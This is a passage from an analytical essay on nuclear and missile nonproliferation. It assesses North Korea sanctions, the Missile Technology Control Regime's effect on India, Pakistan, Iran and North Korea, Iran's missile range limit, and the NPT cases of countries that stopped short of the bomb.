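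The timing helps explain this. By the time the Security Council targeted North Korea's income, the country had tested several bombs and, if Pollack was right, had been making centrifuge parts for at least seven years. It also mines its own uranium. The government still needed money, but it could cut other spending before cutting the weapons program.

### Russia's veto and the substitute for the panel

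The expert panel had monitored the sanctions since June 2009, but its mandate needed renewing every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date, and Russia cannot lift them without American, British and French consent.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October. It uses public sources and information from its members. The UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western claims. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members appear to think the new team lacks the authority of a body the Council created.

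MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, most of them in China, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The ranges are wide because the team has to guess at much of this. Even $450 million is well above North Korea's total exports in 2018. Russia disguises some of these workers as students, and others build military drones there.

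Coal sales have also recovered, though it is unclear by how much. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a Seoul human rights group counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, against 783 in 2019. These counts include every kind of cargo and don't show how much of the rise came after the veto. South Korean intelligence puts coal exports in 2025 at about 1.5 million tons, which the rights group calls a bare minimum. China alone bought about 22 million tons in 2016, so the ban may still be costing North Korea a lot of money.

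By August 2026 the Council could not agree on a chair for its North Korea sanctions committee. China and Russia have argued for easing the sanctions on humanitarian grounds, and they blame Washington for offering North Korea too little to bring it to talks. In October eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement supporting enforcement. North Korea called it a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

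### How large the arsenal is now

SIPRI estimates that North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for at least 90. In April Grossi spoke of "a few dozen", and in August President Trump said 57. South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). He later said that figure came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

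Most of the growth must have come from enriched uranium. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in 2008, and SIPRI's current estimate, which allows for the plutonium used in tests, is only slightly higher. Forty kilograms is enough for perhaps ten bombs.

SIPRI estimates that the older Yongbyon enrichment plant has a capacity of 8,000 to 16,000 separative work units a year, enough for roughly two or three bombs at about 4,800 units each. The IAEA says the second plant there could hold up to 28 cascades. If these are the same size as the six Hecker saw in 2010, a full building would contain over 9,000 centrifuges, more than four times as many as the original hall. North Korea also appears to have started up a new annex in January 2026 at Kangson, an enrichment site near the capital.

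### Did sanctions slow any of this?

Those who think sanctions restrain North Korea can cite Kim's offer at his second summit with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted more and refused. Kim would hardly have offered part of his nuclear complex if the sanctions were doing no harm.

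Supporters can also argue that the arsenal would be larger if North Korea had kept earning billions of dollars a year and been free to import machine tools. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much larger. 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013) listed the effect of sanctions and export controls among the important things outsiders did not know about the enrichment programme. The loss of import records has made that effect harder to determine.

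The opposing case is that North Korea kept expanding its arsenal under sanctions. It had a handful of crude bombs in 2013 and has about 60 warheads now, and it built new enrichment plants both under the strictest sanctions and after enforcement loosened. It has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, but the sanctions adopted that year may not be the reason. Kim declared his nuclear force complete two months after that test and has not resumed testing now that enforcement is weaker, so he may not need another test.

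The sanctions made North Korea poorer and gave the United States something to trade at Hanoi, but they did not visibly reduce the output of bomb material. This is roughly what Miller's theory predicts for a country with so few ties to the United States. The unexpectedly broad 2017 measures led Kim to make an offer, but he did not give in.

Of the four views, the record best supports the negotiated exchange, because only deals have demonstrably stopped production. The Agreed Framework did so for eight years. A later agreement shut the Yongbyon reactor again from 2007 until 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors after a dispute over how to verify its declaration. Both agreements restrained only the plants that inspectors could see, and only while the exchange lasted.

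Motives explain much of the rest. North Korea says it needs the bomb to deter the United States, and in November 2026 Kim called its possession of nuclear weapons "an irreversible reality". *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) reports that the United States still refuses to make concessions without full disarmament, and quotes a scholar who thinks Kim will talk only if Washington accepts North Korea as a nuclear state. A more limited deal, like the one in 1994, would now have to cover North Korea's centrifuge plants, and only North Korea knows how many it has.

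## Did missile controls still bind once the four countries made their own?

North Korea can threaten distant countries with its nuclear bombs only because it also builds missiles, as India, Pakistan and Iran do. Exporting countries try to limit such programmes mainly through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR has no treaty or inspectors, so it depends almost entirely on suppliers refusing to export missile technology.

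### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns hydrogen and oxygen chilled until they turn liquid. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, which makes it useful for lifting heavy communications satellites into high orbits. By 1982 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) knew it needed one.

ISRO had already passed up an early start in cryogenics. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, ISRO set up a small cryogenics team in 1971 and closed it a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined because its engineers were busy learning to build another French engine. When ISRO asked for the technology a decade later, the French price was a thousand times higher. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed.

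In the late 1980s ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop the engine on its own, or six with imported technology. By that estimate, denying India the technology would delay the engine by about nine years.

In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two complete cryogenic stages and the technology to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees (about $128 million). The engine's total impulse, or thrust multiplied by burning time, was almost 50 times the 1.1 million newton-seconds at which the MTCR's strictest category starts. The stage held 12 tonnes of propellant, which would leave the engine at about 4.5 kilometres per second, giving a total impulse of 12,000 × 4,500 = 54 million newton-seconds.

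No country uses such engines in ballistic missiles, because the propellants boil away and the missile cannot be kept fuelled and ready to launch. American officials worried more about the know-how that came with the engine, such as how to join rocket stages, because long-range missiles need it too.

In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) lists a two-year ban on licensed American exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them. It adds that Washington might waive the penalties if they cancelled the deal, but they did not cancel it.

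Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way in 1993 when Washington also offered to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for the International Space Station. The United States would also let Russia launch commercial satellites, a market worth far more than the Indian contract. On 16 July a Russian official handed India's ambassador a note saying that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from transferring the technology. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official who had predicted that Moscow would be too weak to resist American pressure, as saying that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me".

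The most famous success of missile export controls was partly a negotiated exchange with the seller, Russia, rather than with the buyer. The threat of penalties alone had failed to change Russia's position for more than a year.

Under the reduced deal, India still got engines but no technology. It bought seven flight-ready stages and, as FlightGlobal reported, two mock-ups for ground tests. The government later put the total cost at 4 billion rupees in the Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010). Indian scientists claimed that they had already obtained the drawings from Russian colleagues, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. If so, the drawings were of limited help, much as Pakistan still needed years of work after obtaining stolen centrifuge designs.

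ISRO began developing its own cryogenic rocket stage in 1994. The first one failed in flight in April 2010. The second worked on 5 January 2014 and put a satellite of almost two tonnes into orbit. According to the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), this made India the sixth country to master the technology.

### How long was the delay?

ISRO had expected to finish around 1997 with Soviet technology, so it was about 17 years late. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that the achievement should have come two decades earlier, but that would have been ahead of ISRO's schedule.

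Denial explains only part of the 17 years. ISRO worked alone from 1994 and by its own forecast should have finished in 2009, but it took five years longer. It would probably have run late with Soviet help too. Glavkosmos delivered even the finished stages late, and the rocket that carried them first flew in 2001 instead of 1995 or 1996. A reasonable guess is that losing the technology delayed ISRO by about ten years.

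The imported Russian stages helped India less than it had hoped. India had flown six by early 2014, and only two of those launches succeeded. The Russian stages caused two of the failures, and Indian booster motors caused the other two. In the meantime, India paid foreign companies to launch its heavier communications satellites.

### India's missiles over the same years

India's weapons laboratories kept developing missiles while ISRO struggled with its cryogenic engine. They tested the short-range Prithvi in 1988 and the longer-range Agni in 1989. In April 2012, almost two years before the engine worked, they flew the Agni-V, which can travel more than 5,000 kilometres.

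The missiles also came slowly. India paused Agni flights between 1994 and 1999 after American pressure, and it did not deploy the 2,000-kilometre Agni-II until 2011. But when a new government wanted the flights to resume, India restarted them without first having to find a foreign supplier.

One reason for the difference is that India had learned to make solid-fuel motors, which power the Agni, before the MTCR existed. France had licensed a small research rocket to India and helped it set up test facilities for such motors. In cryogenic propulsion, ISRO had only some studies and a few small test engines, and very few countries could sell it the rest of the technology.

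Launching satellites also requires more performance than delivering nuclear warheads. A launcher has to place as much weight as possible in a precise orbit, so a less efficient engine means a smaller satellite. A nuclear missile can be heavier than necessary, miss by a kilometre and still destroy a city. Kemp's 1960s centrifuge is similarly inefficient but adequate for making bomb material. Controls are best at delaying technology that is new to the buyer, has few sellers and has no adequate cruder substitute.

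The MTCR exists to stop missiles, and under its guidelines it is not supposed to impede space programmes. In India, however, it delayed a satellite launcher by about a decade and nuclear missiles by much less. The dispute over Russia's contract with India did help to bring Russia into the regime. Russia adopted matching export controls in January 1993 and joined in 1995, which closed off a supplier that could have provided far more than that one contract covered.

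### Missiles from China and North Korea

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea had less industry than India and relied more on one another and on China, all of them outside the regime.

China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, it nevertheless supplied Pakistan in 1992 and 1993 with M-11 missiles, which have a range of about 300 kilometres. China renewed its promise in 1994, 1998 and 2000, and published a control list close to the MTCR's in 2002. It seems to have stopped selling whole missiles of this kind to Pakistan, but Chinese companies kept selling parts and machinery to several countries. In 2004 the United States vetoed China's application to join the MTCR, partly because of its sales to Pakistan. Karp considers this a missed opportunity, since the regime had bent its rules for nearly every other new member.

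North Korea's trade had a larger effect. It obtained Soviet Scud missiles through Egypt around 1980, copied them, and then built a bigger missile, the Nodong, which it tested in 1993. It sold the Nodong to Pakistan and Iran. Pakistan flew its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998, and Iran flew the Shahab-3 three months later. Khan's laboratory ran the Ghauri program, and American officials have long suspected that Pakistan gave North Korea centrifuge technology in partial exchange for the missiles. Pakistan denies this.

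A single design from a country the MTCR could not reach gave two more countries, Pakistan and Iran, missiles with a range of over 1,000 kilometres. The regime may still have affected which missiles they got. Karp writes that when it began, the worst offenders were Western European countries whose companies were willing to sell large rocket engines to Iraq. Pakistan and Iran had to settle for an enlarged Scud.

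North Korea may have been less self-sufficient than it looked. In 2010 it displayed a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine-launched one, and later analysis suggested that even its Scuds and Nodongs had depended on Russian parts and technology. Russia had belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1995, so either its government had ignored the rules or its companies had evaded them.

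### What the four countries build now

The Indian, Pakistani and North Korean entries below mostly follow Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. Dates are for deployment unless otherwise noted.

| Country | Missile | Range (km) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Prithvi-II | 250–350 | 2003 |
| India | Agni-II | Over 2,000 | 2011 |
| India | Agni-V | Over 5,000 | 2023 |
| Pakistan | Ghauri | 1,250 | 2003 |
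| Pakistan | Shaheen-II | 2,000 | 2014 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-III | 2,750 | Still entering service |
| Iran | Shahab-3 | About 1,300 | First flown 1998 |
| Iran | Khorramshahr | 2,000, as declared | First shown 2017 |
| North Korea | Nodong | About 1,300 | First shown 1993 |
| North Korea | Hwasong-15 | Intercontinental | First shown 2017 |
| North Korea | Hwasong-18 | Intercontinental | First shown 2023 |

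Under the strictest UN sanctions, North Korea moved from the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 to the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which a crew can launch with little preparation. Kristensen and Korda caution that there is no public evidence that North Korea has a working nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile.

Of the four countries, Iran is the hardest to judge on how much it still depends on imports. American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Karp sees this as a sign that Iran still depended on imports. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin thinks Iran had by then built enough industry to continue without imports, although they would speed its progress.

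Rubin's view has held up better. Iran later built several new types of missile under sanctions, although one of them, the Khorramshahr, probably descends from a North Korean missile. Imports could still have made Iran's missiles cheaper or more accurate, so even if Rubin is right, controls may have constrained Iran a little.

### From buyers to sellers

Iran and North Korea have also become suppliers. According to *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* (Davenport and Kim, 2021), UN investigators found evidence that Iran had given missiles to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis have since learned to make some of their own, so the technology has passed from North Korea to Iran and then to a non-state group.

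North Korea's missile sales fell sharply after the early 1990s. The researcher Joshua Pollack attributed this more to a shortage of buyers than to export controls. Russia became a new buyer in late 2023, when North Korea began shipping it short-range ballistic missiles for use against Ukraine. The United States said in September 2024 that Iran had sent Russia missiles too, which Iran denied. Russia belongs to the MTCR, but the regime's rules cover only members' exports, so they do not stop a member from buying missiles abroad.

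### Which programmes stopped, and why

Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, maintains that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". Most countries have neither such weapons nor long-range missiles. In the late 1970s, more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry. Karp adds that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but only four were in 2012.

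The security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu is much more sceptical in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a review of the regime's first 20 years in Arms Control Today. Sidhu calls its success in limiting weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst", and attributes the end of most of the abandoned programmes to politics. The table sets the nine successes that Spector lists beside other developments, drawn mainly from Sidhu, Karp, and Davenport and Kim.

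| Claimed success | What happened | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Condor II, a joint missile of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq | Ended in 1990 | Argentina's politics changed, Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid, and Iraq turned to its own missiles |
| Taiwan's satellite launcher | Abandoned in 1990 | Taiwan later built cruise missiles, including one with a range of 1,200 km |
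| Two Brazilian missiles | Ended in the early 1990s | Politics changed, and Brazil wanted American help with space rockets |
| Chinese missiles for Pakistan | China decided in 1992 not to send them | M-11s arrived anyway |
| India's long-range rockets | Slowed in the 1990s | India resumed testing in 1999 |
| South Africa's missile and space launcher | Abandoned in 1994 | The country had given up its nuclear weapons, and its politics and region had changed |
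| Missiles in Eastern Europe | Scrapped in the 1990s and 2000s | The owners wanted to join NATO and the European Union |
| South Korea's missiles | Limited to 300 km in 2001 | The United States relaxed the limit from 2012 and dropped it in 2021 |
| Libya's missiles | Libya agreed in 2003 to scrap them | It was seeking an end to sanctions, and the work finished only after 2011 |

Four of the nine cases are development programmes that ended and were not revived: Condor II and those of Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa. Eastern Europe and Libya gave up stocks of missiles, many of them ageing Soviet ones. India and South Korea accepted delays or limits that later lapsed. China should not be on the list, at least for the M-11.

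Condor II is the best candidate for a programme that suppliers stopped, because it relied on European companies whose governments had joined the MTCR. But all three partners also had other reasons to leave. Karp, who admires the MTCR, does not think Argentina, Brazil, South Africa or Taiwan stopped because the work had become technically impossible. He notes that several countries that gave up missiles went on building space rockets.

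Spector largely accepts this. He writes that outside events helped in virtually every case and that the regime gave diplomats a standard to invoke when an opportunity arose. This claim is more modest than his headline. It also shifts the credit from refusing sales to offering governments rewards they had begun to want, such as membership, space technology and better relations with the West.

Spector also lists five setbacks: India, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Israel. Each felt threatened by a neighbour or by the United States, and none gave up its missiles for what the regime's members could offer. All but Iran have nuclear weapons to put on their missiles. Iran wanted missiles partly because Iraq had fired Scuds at Iranian cities in the 1980s and Iran could not buy modern aircraft to strike back. The pattern fits the view that motives decide the outcome, although the list is too short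 to rule out differences in technical skill as the explanation.

Sidhu suggests that the MTCR encouraged some programmes it was meant to slow. He points to the burst of missile tests by Israel, India and Pakistan within two years of the regime's founding in April 1987, and to an official Indian statement that home production would reduce vulnerability to embargoes. The tests are weak evidence, because a missile that flew in 1988 was in development well before the regime existed. The Indian statement is better evidence, since an embargo gave weapons scientists a good argument for funding, even if they would have wanted the missiles anyway.

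The controls failed more clearly with cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. According to Alberque and Wright, three countries had them in 1987 and 23 did by 2021. They conclude that the MTCR can delay a determined buyer and raise its costs, but cannot prevent or reverse a programme without other rewards or penalties. The record supports them, since the regime helped reduce the number of countries that tried to build long-range ballistic missiles but did not stop those that persisted from getting them.

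### Iran's 2,000-kilometre limit

For years Iran limited the range of its missiles to 2,000 kilometres, though no supplier had required it to. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in 2021 that he had set the limit over the protests of military figures. Iranian officers described it as a signal to Europe that it was not a target, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Missile Cap Died With Khamenei, Putting Europe Within Reach*. Iran promised in 2017 to stay within the limit, according to The Insider's *Going ballistic*.

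Iran gave up little by accepting the limit, because 2,000 kilometres was enough to reach Israel and the American bases in the Gulf. The limit was still restraint if the officers really wanted longer-range missiles and could build them, but outsiders could not verify it. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and Iran's satellite launchers gave its engineers practice with bigger rockets.

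The limit showed signs of weakening before the 2026 war. In October 2025 Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, the member of parliament who later argued about when to leave the NPT, said that Khamenei had already lifted the limit, though he gave the old figure as 2,200 kilometres, according to Alhurra's *Iran Extends Its Reach*. But the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still publicly affirmed the limit in February 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *Iran missile launch at Diego Garcia exposes gap* (2026).

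Three weeks after the attack of 28 February that killed Khamenei, Iran launched two ballistic missiles at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base. The island is about 3,800 kilometres from the nearest Iranian territory (Binnie, Barton and Niranjan, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). A British official source told AFP that the attempt was unsuccessful, and the base suffered no damage (*Targeting Diego Garcia, Iran sends message about capabilities*, 2026).

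Outsiders do not know what Iran fired. One expert in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's strike attempt on Diego Garcia reveals missile range* suggests that it was a converted space launcher. If so, Iran may have kept its missile forces within the range limit until the war and then improvised. If it was a purpose-built missile, Iran had been developing it while denying that it was doing so, because three weeks is too short to design and build one. Either way, the limit was political, and Iran could exceed it almost as soon as its leaders chose to.

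In early November 2026 the Revolutionary Guard, which runs the missile force, announced that it had lifted its limit on missile range. International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026) reports that the Guard gave no new range and no proof of longer-range weapons. A week later Press TV's *Beyond 2,000 km* (2026) presented Iran's space technology and its progress in propulsion, guidance and re-entry as the means to meet the new leader's call for "no geographical limits".

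Iran's missiles were among the attackers' main grievances, and the war ended the one limit Iran had placed on them. Negotiators have not replaced it. Mid-Day's *West Asia conflict* (2026) reports that after the preliminary deal of June 2026, Iran said its missiles would not be part of further talks. A limit that one leader sets on his own can last for years without inspectors or rewards, but other countries have no agreement to invoke when he dies or changes his mind.

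### India joins the regime

India became the MTCR's 35th member on 27 June 2016, days after failing to get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had voluntarily followed the MTCR's export rules since 2008, and in early June it joined a code of conduct that asks countries to announce missile launches in advance. Italy had delayed India's application over the arrest of two Italian marines in India.

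The United States had made some earlier applicants give up their long-range missiles before joining, and South Africa had to give up its space launcher as well. India kept its missiles and space launchers, as Russia, France and Britain had. Its admission was therefore a reward for good conduct, like its nuclear exemption of 2008. Chaurasiya and Yadav (2024), in *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime*, also stress commercial motives, because India had become a large potential market for controlled goods.

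In return, India accepted duties as an exporter. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås, 2016) explains that a member must consult before selling an item that another member has refused to the same buyer. Nayan and Kolås consider this valuable because many private Indian companies make parts that could go into missiles. The regime gained a potential supplier's cooperation but did not limit India's own missiles. India has since deployed three types of Agni missile with ranges above 3,000 kilometres.

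Missile controls were still limiting one Indian weapon, the BrahMos cruise missile, in 2016, long after India had built ballistic missiles with ten times its range. India makes the BrahMos with Russia, which as a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime could not readily help a non-member build a missile with a range of 300 kilometres or more. The partners kept the range at 290 kilometres. Within about a year of India's admission to the regime, they had extended it to 450, South Asian Voices reports. The speed of the change suggests that the rule, not a technical limit, had kept the range down.

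South Asian Voices also credits membership with helping India launch 104 satellites on one rocket in February 2017. That is doubtful, because the rocket was an Indian type that had been flying since the 1990s and had no cryogenic stage.

### Pakistan's sanctions and America's looser rules

Pakistan has not been welcomed in the same way. Its Shaheen-III can already reach all of India, including the islands in the Bay of Bengal, and by 2024 American officials believed Pakistan was working on a larger missile. That September the State Department sanctioned a Beijing institute it accused of helping Pakistan buy test equipment for large rocket motors. On 18 December it also sanctioned the National Development Complex, the state body that develops Pakistan's ballistic missiles, and three companies in Karachi. A day later Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said Pakistan might eventually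 be able to strike the United States. Pakistan called the sanctions biased and says its missiles are meant only to deter India.

If the accusations are correct, Pakistan makes complete missiles but still buys specialised equipment abroad. Penalties on foreign suppliers could slow its work on a bigger missile, if Chinese companies care about doing business with Americans. Penalties on the National Development Complex will probably have less effect, because it does little business with Americans. Kristensen and Korda list no Pakistani missile with a range above 2,750 kilometres as of January 2026, but that is too soon to tell whether the penalties have had an effect.

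The United States has relaxed its own export rules. In January 2025 President Biden told officials to consider some sales of long-range missiles, large drones and space rockets to trusted partners case by case, instead of refusing them almost automatically as usual. The Trump administration has since loosened the rules for drones further. Alberque and Wright predicted in 2021 that such waivers and reinterpretations would lead members away from the presumption of refusal that is central to the MTCR.

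Russia is moving the same way on space rockets. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, has been discussing the sale of engines and engine technology with India and with China, which is still outside the regime. The talks reportedly concern a family of Soviet-designed engines, the largest of which have about a hundred times the thrust of the engine whose technology Russia withheld from India in 1993.

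## Did the treaty hold for other countries able to build a bomb?

Researchers study India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea because those countries continued their nuclear programs. A fair test of restraint also has to include countries that could have built a bomb, or were on the way to one, and stopped.

Many countries able to build a bomb hardly tried. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among those that explored the idea and went no further. He thinks a lack of motive was a large part of the reason, but adds that motives are inherently hard to study. The five countries in the table did more than explore the idea.

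| Country | Furthest point | What it made at home | End of weapons-related work | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | A small enrichment plant | The plant | By 1991 | 1995 |
| Brazil | Working centrifuges and a shaft suited to a nuclear test | The centrifuges | 1990 | 1998 |
| South Africa | Six bombs | The enrichment plant and the bombs | 1989–91 | 1991 |
| South Korea | A contract for a French reprocessing plant | Very little | Mostly 1976 | 1975 |
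| Taiwan | A Canadian reactor and small laboratories for separating plutonium | Some of the laboratories | 1977, then again in 1988 | 1970 |

### Brazil and Argentina

In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Because everything in the deal was under safeguards and the enrichment method worked poorly, the Brazilian navy began developing centrifuges in secret at the end of the 1970s. By 1982 it had enriched a little uranium. Some Brazilian engineers had trained under the German deal, but the centrifuge was largely their own.

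Argentina built a plant that enriched uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers, an older method than the centrifuge. Its military government revealed the plant in November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected president. Officials said they had built it because the United States would no longer reliably supply enriched uranium. If so, denying Argentina enriched uranium helped start production there.

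Neither country seems to have firmly decided to build a bomb, though both kept the option open. Both also refused for decades to join the NPT, which they considered unfair. Argentine diplomats described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

The two governments settled the matter with each other first. Brazil's president toured the Argentine enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited the Brazilian one the next year. In 1990 a new Brazilian president, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly closed the shaft the air force had dug in the Amazon region. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency under which they inspect each other's plants. They also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, years before either joined the treaty.

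Supply controls cannot explain this, since both countries could already enrich uranium, but the controls may have helped settle the terms. In 1990 West Germany, Brazil's main nuclear partner, announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts, and the other big exporters adopted the same rule in 1992. Countries that wanted foreign reactors then had a reason to let inspectors in.

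The two countries' motives explain more. Neither had an enemy that a bomb would deter, and the main military argument for a programme was that the neighbour might have one. Their elected governments were short of money and wanted to trade with each other, so they had little reason to continue the rivalry. The mutual inspections were a bargain between the two rivals, and no outside power offered them anything in return. The bargain also left the technology in place. Brazil still makes some of its reactor fuel with its own centrifuges, so it limits how it uses enrichment but keeps the ability.

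### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

South Africa needed little from abroad. It mined its own uranium and enriched it by its own method, which spun uranium gas through narrow tubes at high speed. The process used a lot of electricity, but it had produced highly enriched uranium by 1978. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, South Africa made its own. Its bombs had a crude design that did not need a test, and each used about 55 kilograms of uranium.

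Foreign pressure stopped a South African test in 1977. A Soviet satellite had spotted the site South Africa prepared in the Kalahari Desert, and Washington and other governments demanded an explanation. South Africa abandoned the site but built six bombs over the following decade, despite an arms embargo and growing sanctions over apartheid, its system of white minority rule.

The South African government's situation changed in the late 1980s. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. F.W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered an end to the programme within months. Workers had taken the bombs apart by mid-1991, and South Africa joined the NPT that July. De Klerk did not tell the public about the weapons until March 1993.

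De Klerk said the threat had gone and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Others suspect he did not want a black-led government to inherit them. Both explanations concern the government's motives rather than limits on what it could buy.

Sanctions deserve some credit, since de Klerk wanted relief from them. But they targeted apartheid, and South Africa built most of its bombs while they were in place. It dismantled the weapons before anyone outside had offered anything in return, so a negotiated exchange explains little here. The case shows that a country can give up even a finished, home-made arsenal, provided its own reasons for having one disappear.

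### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on imports when they tried to build a bomb. Their cases are therefore a good test of penalties but a poor guide to a country that can make its own equipment.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme after the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw a third of its troops. Park's officials negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. Washington told South Korea that the purchase would put the whole alliance at risk, including American support for South Korea's civilian power reactors, and also pressed the sellers. South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

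Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the type India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion, and had begun work on separating plutonium. The United States made Taiwan stop this work in 1977. Taiwan resumed it in the 1980s and continued until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at its nuclear institute who was informing for the CIA, fled to the United States. Within weeks, the United States had made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

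These cases fit Miller's argument that threats work on governments that depend on the United States. Supply controls mattered too, because neither government could have quickly replaced a French plant or a Canadian reactor. The effects of the threats and the supply controls are hard to separate because Washington used both at once.

The dates also suggest that American protection helped keep South Korea and Taiwan from building a bomb. South Korean interest in a bomb grew when American troops left in the early 1970s, and again when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground combat troops. Taiwan's second attempt came after the United States ended its defence treaty with the island. A threat to withdraw protection works only while the ally still has protection to lose, and carrying it out would give the ally a stronger reason to want the bomb.

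### What statistics can show about the treaty

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the NPT only after their governments had decided against nuclear weapons for reasons other than the treaty. Taiwan and South Korea were members during some or all of their weapons work, so signing did not stop them from trying. Iraq and Libya also ran secret programmes while they were members.

Five or seven cases are too few to show how the treaty affects countries in general, so many researchers have turned to statistics. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, counts 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

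The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because governments choose whether to join. If members pursue the bomb less often than non-members, the treaty may have restrained them, or it may have attracted governments that never wanted a bomb. Such governments give up nothing by joining and get access to nuclear trade.

A government that wants a bomb might also join, under pressure from allies or to get that same trade, and then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. Or a government might join sincerely and be replaced by one that regrets joining but is afraid to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains both of these governments, but not one that never wanted a bomb. All three look alike from outside, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't.

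Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Working with country-years, as Petrovics did, they first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired country-years of members with country-years of non-members that were very similar in their likelihood of joining and on other measures.

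The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for treaty members and almost six times as high, 6.65 percent, for non-members. Members were also less likely to acquire a bomb.

The standard objection is that countries' decisions to join reflected intentions they already had, and that matching can correct for this only if researchers can measure those intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they cannot measure them perfectly, but they found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. CSIS calls their estimate the most credible so far but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect, because governments did not join at random.

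A hidden factor of that size is plausible. A leader's private decision to give up the bomb, like de Klerk's, affects both whether the country joins the treaty and whether it builds weapons. If the model does not capture that decision, it attributes every later year without weapons-building to the treaty. The estimate is good evidence that membership and restraint are correlated, and somewhat weaker evidence that the treaty reduces the risk by as much as five-sixths.

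A treaty can be useful even if most of the countries that join it were already willing to forgo the bomb. Once Brazil and Argentina could check that the other was not building a bomb, each had less reason to want one. The NPT offers the same reassurance to many more countries.

### Did the four programmes set off others?

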